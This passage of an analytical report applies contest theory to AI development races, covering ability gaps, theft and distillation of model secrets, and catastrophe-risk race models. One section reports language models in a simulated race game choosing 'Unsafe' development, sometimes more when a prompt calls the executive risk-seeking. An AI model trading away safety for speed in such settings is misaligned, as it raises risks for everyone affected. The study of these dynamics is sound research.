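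If α is 0, β is 0.5, and the two players expect to win with chances of 2/3 and 1/3, the stronger player spends 10 percent less than in an equal contest and the weaker player spends 21 percent less. That is the right pattern, but the stronger player's reduction is only slightly smaller than the 11 percent that the model predicts without disappointment. At this ability ratio, no values of α and β bring it below about 9 percent if the two expected chances add up to one. The reduction disappears only if at least one player is too optimistic. Overconfident favorites are plausible, but overconfidence would then explain much of the pattern.

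A simpler explanation is that people want to win for its own sake. Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues (2021), in *Inequality and Competitive Effort*, compared two-player Tullock contests where players differed in resources, ability or possible outcomes. Overall effort was greatest when abilities differed, because disadvantaged players reacted very aggressively. This goes against the idea that weaker players simply back down, but comparing kinds of inequality doesn't by itself show that unequal abilities produce more effort than equal ones.

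In a second study, Fallucchi and colleagues varied the size of the ability gap. Advantaged players exploited their position, while disadvantaged players either gave up or matched their opponents. An average can hide this split. If half of the weaker players spend nothing and half spend 250 points, the average is 125, which none of them spent. An analyst assessing a single laggard would therefore find it more useful to know which group it belongs to.

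People also tend to overspend in contests. Sheremeta (2013) reports that participants in experiments on both Tullock contests and all-pay auctions spent significantly more than the equilibrium prediction. In March and Sahm's equal contests with the small prize, overspending fell as players gained experience, from 43 percent in the first five rounds to 16 percent in the last five. Proposed causes of overspending include mistakes, slow learning and the joy of winning.

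Overspending biases estimates of the effect of leveling only if the excess changes with the gap, as it did in Munich, where the stronger players overspent by 17 percent with the large prize and the weaker players underspent by 14 percent. If everyone spends 20 percent too much whatever the gap, closing the gap still raises spending by the predicted percentage.

### Uneven contests without luck

The all-pay auction predicts a much larger effect of leveling, and experiments support at least the direction of that effect. In *Investing Even in Uneven Contests*, Hart, Avrahami and colleagues (2015) studied contests in which contestants differed in resources or in how much they valued the prize. *Enlarging the market yet decreasing the profit* (2016) cites their work as part of the evidence that inequality lowers total investment, especially by weaker contestants.

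Hart and colleagues explain changes from one round to the next by regret. After a win, a player may regret having invested too much, and after a loss, too little. A player guided by regret reacts to their own last result, without working out what the rival will do. If companies behave this way, a leader may have to lose something before it responds to a rival catching up.

*Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants* (2016) tested two ways of helping weaker bidders, caps on bids and tie-breaking rules in their favor, and found that both significantly reduced discouragement. According to Brox and Goller, the published version found that stronger bidders then bid less aggressively, which offset the overall benefit. Like the biased rules compared earlier with real catch-up, these measures improved the weaker bidders' terms but not their ability.

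Unequal budgets can have a different effect from unequal abilities. In a team experiment reported in *‘Doggedness’ or ‘disengagement’?* (Hargreaves Heap, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2015), competition raised contributions when inequality between the teams was moderate, but not when it was high. The poorer teams competed hardest when inequality was moderate, and the richer teams disengaged when it was high.

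### Darts players and the gap between them

The most detailed field evidence comes from professional darts. Brox and Goller analyzed 4,776 matches played between 2010 and 2020 by more than 400 players. They measured a player's ability by his or her scoring average over the previous two years. They measured performance by the average score per three darts over the first nine darts of each leg, when players simply try to score as much as they can. Tournament draws pair players largely at random, so the ability gap in a match doesn't depend on how hard either player intends to try.

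When the ratio of the players' abilities was one standard deviation (about 5 percent) higher, the weaker player scored about 0.75 points less and the stronger one about 0.3 points more. Opponents typically differ by about 5 points. Narrowing the gap by one standard deviation therefore helps the weaker player and slightly hurts the stronger one, and their average score rises by about 0.2 points out of 100, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

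The two effects canceled out in the first half of matches. In the second half, a wider gap lowered average performance by about 0.5 points, and the stronger player's gain disappeared. By then the weaker player is often behind, so some of the drop may come from the score rather than the difference in ability. The race models predict the same kind of drop even between equally able rivals.

Brox and Goller also looked at the head start a player gets from throwing first in a leg. That player never gets fewer darts than the opponent and sometimes gets more. When the weaker player started the match, the stronger one was 7.5 percentage points less likely to win. The weaker player's average rose by 0.7 points, and the stronger player's didn't change significantly. In the lottery contest, by contrast, a head start makes its owner do less new work. But a player who throws first still has to score every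 point, unlike a contestant who already owns a finished component. The players throw one dart each to decide who starts, so the researchers had to adjust for ability and experience.

The darts scores don't measure effort. Both players throw nine darts however motivated they are, and a lower score could mean less concentration or more nerves. Brox and Goller's explanations for the stronger player's results are choking under pressure in close matches and fear of regret after losing to a much weaker opponent. If strong players choke, a narrower gap could make them try harder and still score worse. Choking doesn't affect how much a company spends on research, so these results are better evidence about the quality of work under pressure than about spending.

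The same study found that stronger players performed worse when their likely next opponent was better, while weaker players' performance didn't change. Winning the current match is worth less to someone who will probably lose the next one. So the value of winning can change along with the ability gap, and an analyst who ignores this may overestimate the gap's effect.

### Golf, tennis and paid work

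Brown's 2011 study of elite golf is probably the best-known field evidence for discouragement. According to Brox and Goller's summary, Brown used Tiger Woods's unexpected absences from tournaments to show that a superstar's presence can hurt other players' performance. In golf, the effect appeared only when the ability gap was large enough, whereas in darts it appeared even with moderate gaps.

Besides widening the ability gap, a superstar adds a contestant, lowers everyone else's chance of winning, and may draw bigger crowds. How rivals respond to the star is also weak evidence about total effort. For example, if a star with a unit cost of 0.5 joins a lottery contest among ten equal rivals with unit costs of 1, each rival's effort falls by about half, but total effort rises by about 6%.

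| | Each ordinary rival's effort | Total effective effort | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal rivals | 0.090 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| An eleventh ordinary rival joins | 0.083 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| A star joins instead | 0.045 | 0.952 | 0.703 |

The star's presence halves each ordinary player's effort, but total effective effort rises because the star adds more than the others withdraw. A researcher who measured only the ordinary players' effort would see a large drop and could wrongly conclude that the total had fallen.

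Franke's 2012 study of amateur golf comes closer to testing leveling. Golfers performed better under scoring rules that account for differences in ability. But a handicap is a biased rule, so the result is weaker evidence about catch-up. March and Sahm count both this study and Sunde's 2009 study of professional tennis as evidence that discouragement affects the two sides differently.

The effect of ability gaps also seems to depend on how rewards are shared. Brox and Goller cite Chan, Li and Pierce, who found that differences in ability among salespeople improved a firm's results under team pay but hurt them under individual pay. They also cite Gross's 2020 study of commercial logo competitions, which found that some competition made designers more creative but very intense competition made them less creative. If AI research is like logo design in this respect, a closer race could produce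 more work but fewer new ideas.

### People in an AI race game

Two studies from 2026 use a game framed around AI. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, to move forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, to move forward 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

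Unsafe also earned players more points immediately. If both players chose Safe in a round, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

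A race lasts nine rounds on average, which gives these expected earnings for players who never change their choice:

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe, each earns | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Both always Unsafe, each earns | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Only one always Unsafe, that player earns | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Only one always Unsafe, the Safe player earns | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

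Taking a risk occasionally can earn far more points than taking it constantly. Against a rival who plays Safe for all nine rounds, a single Unsafe choice wins the race by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that one choice carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and the player expects about 99 points instead of 59. Being slightly behind therefore loses a player many points in this game, and one Unsafe choice may be enough to make up the gap.

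The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions after the first round. They chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the two higher levels and found no significant difference. They added the 10 percent version later, and 69 percent of its players came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version, so the difference between the 10 percent level and the higher ones is less certain.

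The finding about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048).

The link between being behind and choosing Unsafe also depends on what happened in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients shows that players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly less likely to choose it again when they were behind. In the simpler model, which estimates one effect of position for all situations, being behind made no clear difference. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its evidence. The rival's last move was a much better predictor. In the simpler model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.3 times as high after the rival had chosen it.

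Players got ahead or fell behind through their own choices rather than by assignment. Choosing Unsafe is the quickest way to get ahead, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

More importantly for the question of total effort, the players couldn't reduce their effort or spending when they fell behind, and Unsafe play carried no penalty until the race was over. The game measures willingness to take risks. In a real race, a competitor discouraged by falling behind might cut its budget but take more risks with what remains, so total spending would fall while the danger rose.

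### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and 56 percent for the human players. The humans varied much more among themselves than any of the models did.

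Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players for two small OpenAI models. They recorded how often each model chose Unsafe when it was leading or tied for the lead, in the middle, or strictly last. In some races, the prompt described the company's executive as risk-seeking.

| | Leading | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking executive | 63% | 54% | 50% |
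| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 84% | 85% | 87% |

GPT-5-nano took more risks when behind, but a single description in the prompt reversed this pattern. Pham and colleagues suggest that selection explains the reversal, because copies of the model that gamble often are more likely to be in the lead. Position hardly mattered for GPT-5.4-nano. Across models, replacing the most cautious description with the most risk-seeking one raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, far more than any effect of position.

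It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. This is weak evidence about the stronger models, but it does mean that a sensible-looking series of moves doesn't prove that a model is responding to its position.

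These races come close to a test of entry, because the number of players varies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither rate rises or falls steadily as players are added, and each extra player also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

### Testing leveling against entry

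Studies of contests usually vary either the gap or the number of contestants. Brox and Goller mention a 2011 study by Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani on how the number of competitors affects effort on online platforms, but that study leaves out ability differences. In a 2016 study, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti examined how contestants of different ability respond to more competitors. This comes closer to testing the effect of a narrower gap, but adding competitors doesn't show what would have happened if a laggard had caught up.

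A policy can also narrow the ability gap and change who enters at the same time. Chowdhury and colleagues cite work by Niederle and others showing that able women sometimes stay out of competitions and that affirmative action can bring them in. A policy meant to level a contest may therefore raise total effort mostly by drawing in more able contestants, and anyone comparing only the totals before and after would wrongly attribute the increase to the narrower gap.

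A laboratory lottery could compare adding a second weak player with full catch-up. As calculated earlier, a second weak player should raise spending more than full catch-up does when the weaker player is half as able as the stronger one, but less when the weaker player is only a quarter as able. An experiment with both gaps would therefore test the theory much better than one with a single gap. It should also change the contest partway through a session, because March and Sahm compared separate groups with fixed gaps, so none of their players saw a weaker opponent catch up.

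Overspending would probably favor entry over catch-up. Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, revisit data pooled from 30 Tullock contests, in which earlier analyses had found that people overspend more as the number of contestants grows. If two contestants spend 20 percent more than predicted and three spend 30 percent more, catch-up adds more spending than a weak entrant only when the laggard's unit cost starts above about 2.9 times the leader's, instead of 2.5 times. If that ratio starts at four, catch-up would still add more unless overspending inflated the three-player total by 35 percent more than the two-player total.

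## Working out what a theft changes for an AI developer

Stealing an AI developer's secrets can speed up a race or slow it down, depending on the kind of secret stolen. Before using any of the formulas, an analyst has to decide whether the theft gives the laggard a head start, lowers its unit cost or opens a leak.

### What a thief can take

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, sorts a developer's secrets into the trained models themselves and the three inputs that go into them: algorithms, data and hardware. (Helen Toner heads a technology policy center at Georgetown University and is a former member of OpenAI's board.)

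*Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. A thief who gets this file skips months of research and, by Toner's estimate, tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in costs. Stolen weights mostly give the thief a head start, because they contain progress the developer has already made.

*Algorithmic secrets* are the methods, code and know-how used in training. Some can be stated in a single sentence. Stealing them lowers the thief's unit cost because they make every later training run more productive.

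*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but the disputes are about companies doing it with a competitor's model. Toner points out that distillation can't copy a whole model, but it can let a developer speed up or skip parts of its own training. Each new model the leader releases gives the copier something new to learn from, so repeated distillation is a form of leakage.

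| What the laggard gets | What it mainly changes | When that may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Head start | The stolen model also speeds up the thief's research |
| Training methods and code | Unit cost | The methods soon go out of date |
| Training data | Head start | The thief can reuse the data for many later models |
| A steady supply of the leader's outputs | Leakage | The laggard needs a lot of its own work to benefit |

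Weights are the hardest to classify, because AI companies increasingly use their own models to do research, and a thief could do the same. Without a theft, a laggard with a unit cost of 4 produces 0.04 units of effective effort and the leader produces 0.16. If the laggard steals weights worth 0.03 and its unit cost stays the same, it adds only 0.01 of its own, so total new effort falls from 0.20 to 0.17. But if the stolen model also lowers the laggard's unit cost below about 3.35, which requires only about 20 percent more progress per dollar, total new effort is higher than it was before the theft.

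A gain of that size is plausible. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) called the benefit that leading companies got from using AI in their own research "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and predicted that this would probably change within a few years. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress.)

The effect on total effort also depends on the size of the head start. If the weights are worth 0.10, the laggard in this example stops working and the leader raises its effort to 0.216, so the total rises slightly. This is the exception that Franke and colleagues found for very weak laggards. A real developer would probably keep working to prepare for the next round.

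Distillation is also hard to classify as either leakage or a lower unit cost. The leakage formula leaves out the training that the laggard still has to run. Epoch AI describes the benefit as needing less computing power for the same capability, which sounds more like a lower unit cost. One test is whether the laggard's advantage would fade if the leader stopped releasing models. If it would, distillation is better treated as leakage.

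### Known thefts and accusations of copying

Toner lists three thefts of AI secrets:

- In 2023, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. That could lower a rival's unit cost.
- In January 2026, a US court convicted Linwei Ding of taking confidential information from Google, much of it about the company's AI chips. It was the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Chip designs are of little use without access to the most advanced factories, most of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC.
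- In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US developers. That could give a rival a head start in data.

The list doesn't include a theft of a leading model's weights.

The distillation accusations involve much more activity. In early 2026, Anthropic reported more than 16 million interactions with its models that it judged to be distillation attempts by the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek and others of distillation in a memo to Congress, which Mahmood described in testimony to a House committee.

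The US government then made similar accusations. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of copying American models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported in *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In September, three US security agencies named six companies: the three Anthropic had named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported.

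Sources disagree about how much the copying helps. According to CyberScoop, the agencies see the scale of the copying as a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's AI industrial policy. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and says the public evidence doesn't show how large its role is. Epoch AI roughly guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold but doesn't close it.

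The number of tokens shows that the companies find copying worthwhile, but it is a poor measure of how much of the leader's work reaches them. The effects of making copying harder are more informative. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because US companies had become better at preventing distillation. This suggests that Z.AI had been benefiting from distillation, though the explanation for the delay comes from one unnamed person.

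### How far behind the laggards are

Most estimates put the best Chinese models between four and eight months behind the best American ones. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many test results, the lag averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 and ranged from four to 14. A separate Epoch AI comparison for early 2026 put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months behind the best closed ones. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

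The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results implied about two. CAISI's figure is more convincing because the center chose its tests in advance and some of them were not public. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months for recent open-weight models on cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

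A model can look level with the leaders on one test and far behind on another. On its release in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading US models in a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 12 wins over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

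The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that these cyber results support the accusation that Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model. They are weak evidence, since a developer that concentrated on coding could produce the same pattern.

None of these measures gives the laggard's unit cost, c, and several other published figures are easy to mistake for it:

- **Differences in test scores.** Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 percent between the top models, from Stanford's AI Index. The last few points on a test can be cheap or very expensive to gain.
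- **Odds of solving a task.** CAISI's ratings imply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had more than 12 times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task. The formulas need the odds of winning the race.
- **Computing budgets.** Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.AI's other name) combined. That is a difference in spending. In a two-player lottery contest both sides spend the same, so such a large difference suggests that the laggards value the prize less or can't buy all the computing they want.
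- **The cost of matching an old result.** Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of the training computation of OpenAI's o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Repeating a known result is often cheaper than finding a new one.

An analyst can instead estimate the leader's chance of winning and infer c from it. Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index has been American. This suggests a high chance for the United States as a whole, but a lower one for any single American company, which also has American rivals.

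### What a theft leaves out

A thief still needs chips to run stolen software, and access to chips depends heavily on US policy. In January 2026, US regulators began reviewing exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie. In May they confirmed that Chinese-owned companies need a license for advanced chips wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Chinese developers could still rent computing power in foreign data centers, but a rule that took effect on November 19 now requires licenses for large amounts of it.

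Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. No delay at Moonshot has been reported yet. One source said the rule could delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

A shortage of chips works like a cap on the laggard's spending. Suppose it can spend at most 0.10, and a theft then halves its unit cost from 4 to 2. The leader's best response formula gives these totals:

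| | Before the theft | After the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, no cap | 0.320 | 0.444 |
| Spending, laggard capped at 0.10 | 0.233 | 0.274 |
| Effective effort, no cap | 0.200 | 0.333 |
| Effective effort, laggard capped at 0.10 | 0.158 | 0.224 |

With the cap, total spending rises by only a third as much. All of the increase comes from the leader, because the laggard was already spending as much as it could.

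The thief also needs time and skilled staff. Epoch AI notes that a company that learned a new model's methods on the day of its release would still have to train its own model, which might take three months. That is almost half of the average seven-month lag, although a thief who got the methods before release could start earlier. A developer that uses distillation still needs the equipment and training environments in which a model learns by trial and error.

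A bigger budget also makes a lead last longer. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of more efficient training. The *access effect* lets smaller developers reach a level that only the largest could afford before. The *performance effect* lets the largest developers get further with the same money. A leader with ten times its rival's computing power can therefore stay ahead even if the rival trains just as efficiently, unless performance reaches a ceiling where extra computing power adds little.

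For the same reason, a laggard that catches up may fall behind again. A lag that stays at about seven months means both sides have been improving at about the same pace. But some of the laggard's pace may come from copying, and once it has caught up, it has less left to copy. If it then improves at two thirds of the leader's pace, the seven-month gap returns after 21 months, or after 14 months at half the leader's pace.

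### A worked case

Suppose two AI developers compete under the lottery rule. The laggard breaks into the leader's systems, takes its training methods and code, and keeps access afterwards. The numbers below are hypothetical.

1. **Classify the theft.** The methods and code lower the laggard's unit cost. The continuing access is leakage. The laggard doesn't get any weights, so it has no head start.
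2. **Choose the measure.** If the concern is that the race will produce dangerous systems sooner, the measure is effective effort.
3. **Place the gap.** Say the leader had an 80 percent chance of winning before the theft, which makes c equal to 4. The laggard is still short of chips and experienced staff, so its unit cost falls only to 2. Without leakage, total effective effort would rise from 0.200 to 0.333.
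4. **Allow for leakage.** Suppose a quarter of the leader's further work also counts for the laggard. Total effective effort is then (1 + c)/(1 + c + cs)², which follows from the earlier leakage model. With c = 2 and s = 0.25, it is 0.245.
5. **Compare with a new rival.** If there had been no theft but a third developer had entered with a unit cost of 4, total effective effort would have risen to 0.222.

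The theft adds 0.045 and the new rival adds 0.022, so the theft speeds up the race about twice as much.

Now change only the leakage, from a quarter of the leader's work to a half.

| | Effective effort | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 0.200 | 0.320 |
| Theft, a quarter leaks | 0.245 | 0.327 |
| Theft, half leaks | 0.188 | 0.250 |
| No theft, new rival with a unit cost of 4 | 0.222 | 0.370 |

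The conclusion now reverses, with the theft slowing the race and a new rival still speeding it up. The new rival has the larger effect once leakage exceeds about 34 percent, and above about 44 percent the theft lowers total effective effort. There is too little public evidence on AI companies to say which side of those thresholds a real case would fall on. For someone worried about wasted resources, the new rival is worse in both versions because it raises spending more.

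If the leader doesn't notice the theft and keeps its effort at 0.16, total effective effort is about 0.203, slightly more than before the theft, even when half of the leader's work leaks.

The new rival's ability matters just as much. With leakage back at a quarter, a newcomer with a unit cost of 3 instead of 4 would raise total effective effort to 0.25, slightly more than the theft does. A well-funded American start-up that can buy all the chips it wants might well have a unit cost that low. If its unit cost matched the leader's, the total would reach 0.5.

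## Checking the answer against models of AI races

Unlike models of ordinary contests, models of AI races include the risk of a disaster that would hurt every developer, whoever caused it. "Racing" in these models can mean neglecting safety, pushing the technology further before stopping, or putting more computing power into research, so their results don't translate directly into total effort. Some of the models also assume that all developers are equally able, so they can show the effect of adding a developer but not of a laggard catching up.

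### A smaller lead means less safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let teams differ in capability. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and that team's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster. Racing here means giving up safety to win.

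A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the rival. At e = 1, the rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every team's capability, and let Δ be the leader's lead over the second-best team. We can find the leader's safety level, s, in three steps.

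1. To overtake the leader, the second team must cut its safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins and expects a payoff of about s − Δ.
2. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s.
3. The leader can raise its safety until these two payoffs are equal, which gives

s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

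A theft that closes half of that gap raises the chance of disaster to 85 percent. A complete theft eliminates the lead, so the leader takes no precautions and disaster is certain. As in the all-pay auction, closing the last part of a gap still matters because luck doesn't affect who wins.

Adding teams shrinks the lead more gradually. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Their formula for the distribution of leads implies an average lead of μ/(n + 1) among n teams, which is a third of μ with two teams, a quarter with three and a fifth with four.

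To compare a theft with a new team directly, suppose the range is 0 to 1, the leader's capability is 0.6 and the laggard's is 0.3. A newcomer then has three possible effects:

- It is weaker than the laggard 30 percent of the time and changes nothing.
- It lands between the two 30 percent of the time and cuts the lead to 0.15 on average.
- It becomes the new leader 40 percent of the time, with an average lead of 0.2.

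The average lead falls from 0.3 to 0.215, so with full enmity the chance of disaster rises from 70 to 78.5 percent. A theft would do as much harm by closing only 28 percent of the gap. But a newcomer with a capability above 0.9 would make the race safer, because its lead would be larger than the previous leader's.

What the teams know also matters. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2.

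| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |

Espionage might therefore make a race more dangerous even if the spy takes nothing useful, although the model covers only cases in which all teams learn the same kind of thing. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With capabilities between 0 and 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

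If the leader doesn't notice a theft, the theft at first mainly changes who wins. In the example with a lead of 0.3, the leader keeps its safety at 0.3. The thief, now equally capable, wins by setting its safety slightly lower, so the chance of disaster stays at about 70 percent. That chance rises to 100 percent once the leader finds out and both sides respond.

### A level rival keeps the leader going for longer

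*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) measures racing by how far the most advanced firm pushes the technology before it stops. Two identical firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. More advanced technology earns more profit, but advancing the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's percentage gain in profit from advancing further never falls, and may rise, when its rival is more advanced. They therefore partly assume the effect of closeness. Their example with a logit rule, in which market shares depend on the difference between the firms' technology levels, shows how large the effect can be.

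Advancing raises the profit of a leader with market share m at the rate β + γ(1 − m), where β is the gain from better technology alone and γ measures how strongly market share responds to a lead. The leader stops when this rate falls to the rate at which disaster strikes, λ₀e^(κt), where t is its technology level. One of the paper's illustrations uses β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4.

If the rival is level, each firm has half the market, and the stopping point solves

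0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2e^(0.4t)

which gives t = 3.47. If the rival is stuck at the starting line, the leader's share grows as it advances, and the equation becomes

0.3 + 1/(eᵗ + 1) = 0.2e^(0.4t)

which gives t = 1.91. The leader therefore goes about 80 percent further when its rival is level. Adding up the disaster rate along the way gives a 78 percent chance of disaster with a level rival and 44 percent with a distant one. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, Fudenberg and Koh prove that the frontier always ends up between these two stopping points.

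The model can't compare catch-up with entry because its firms are identical. But the example extends easily to three firms if each firm's share depends on its technology relative to both rivals'. The table shows how far the leader would go if distant rivals stayed at the starting line.

| The leader's rivals | Stopping point | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| One distant | 1.91 | 44% |
| Two distant | 2.20 | 51% |
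| One level | 3.47 | 78% |
| One level, one distant | 3.49 | 78% |
| Two level | 3.94 | 85% |

As in the earlier contests with a wide gap, total effort rises far more when a laggard fully catches up than when a second distant rival enters. It rises slightly more still when the new rival is at the leader's level.

The model leaves out the cost of research, which can lead a laggard to give up. In the model, the only downside of continuing is the risk of disaster. A firm with a small market share makes a large percentage gain from its next step and has little profit to lose, so it has a strong reason to continue. That is plausible for a laggard with generous backers, but less so for one running out of money for chips.

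### More labs usually means more racing

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) define racing as spending resources on speed instead of safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of disaster. Above a critical number of firms, every firm races even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for it. Dziuda explains in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

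One of these findings about entry also bears on theft. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical number of firms. According to the Harris School article, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then invest in both speed and safety. If stolen methods work like extra resources, a theft could speed up a race between a few developers without making it more dangerous. However, the finding applies when every firm gets more resources, and a theft helps only one firm.

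In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) measures racing as the share of computing power that a lab puts into making AI more capable. In the model, the labs are equal, and each keeps its own computing power when others join. Gan calculates a *hurdle*, the cut in danger that a lab requires to accept one more month of delay, and a higher hurdle means a faster race.

With N labs, the hurdle is

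Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only the danger to itself, which is one Nth of the harm its speed does to all of them. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. (π falls as labs join, but not by enough to offset this.)

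| Labs | Hurdle, percent a month | Computing power used for research | Length of the race, months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The race starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan set κ so that three labs would use half their computing power for research, and took the 75 percent figure from a published scenario. The direction of the changes is therefore more informative than the levels.

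The table also assumes that total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab adds its own danger, the hurdle is about 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 percent for three and 8.0 percent for four. A fourth lab therefore makes each of the others race slightly less, but total danger still rises in Gan's examples because there are more labs that could cause a disaster.

### Adding an ability gap to Gan's model

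We can't see the effect of catch-up when the labs are equal, but Gan's rule for winning allows for a head start. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals, who are level with each other, wins 55 percent of the time. To see how this changes the incentive to race, let p be a lab's chance of winning and use Gan's baseline, in which the prize is worth three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins.

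1. Arriving a month sooner raises p at the rate 0.075p(1 − p).
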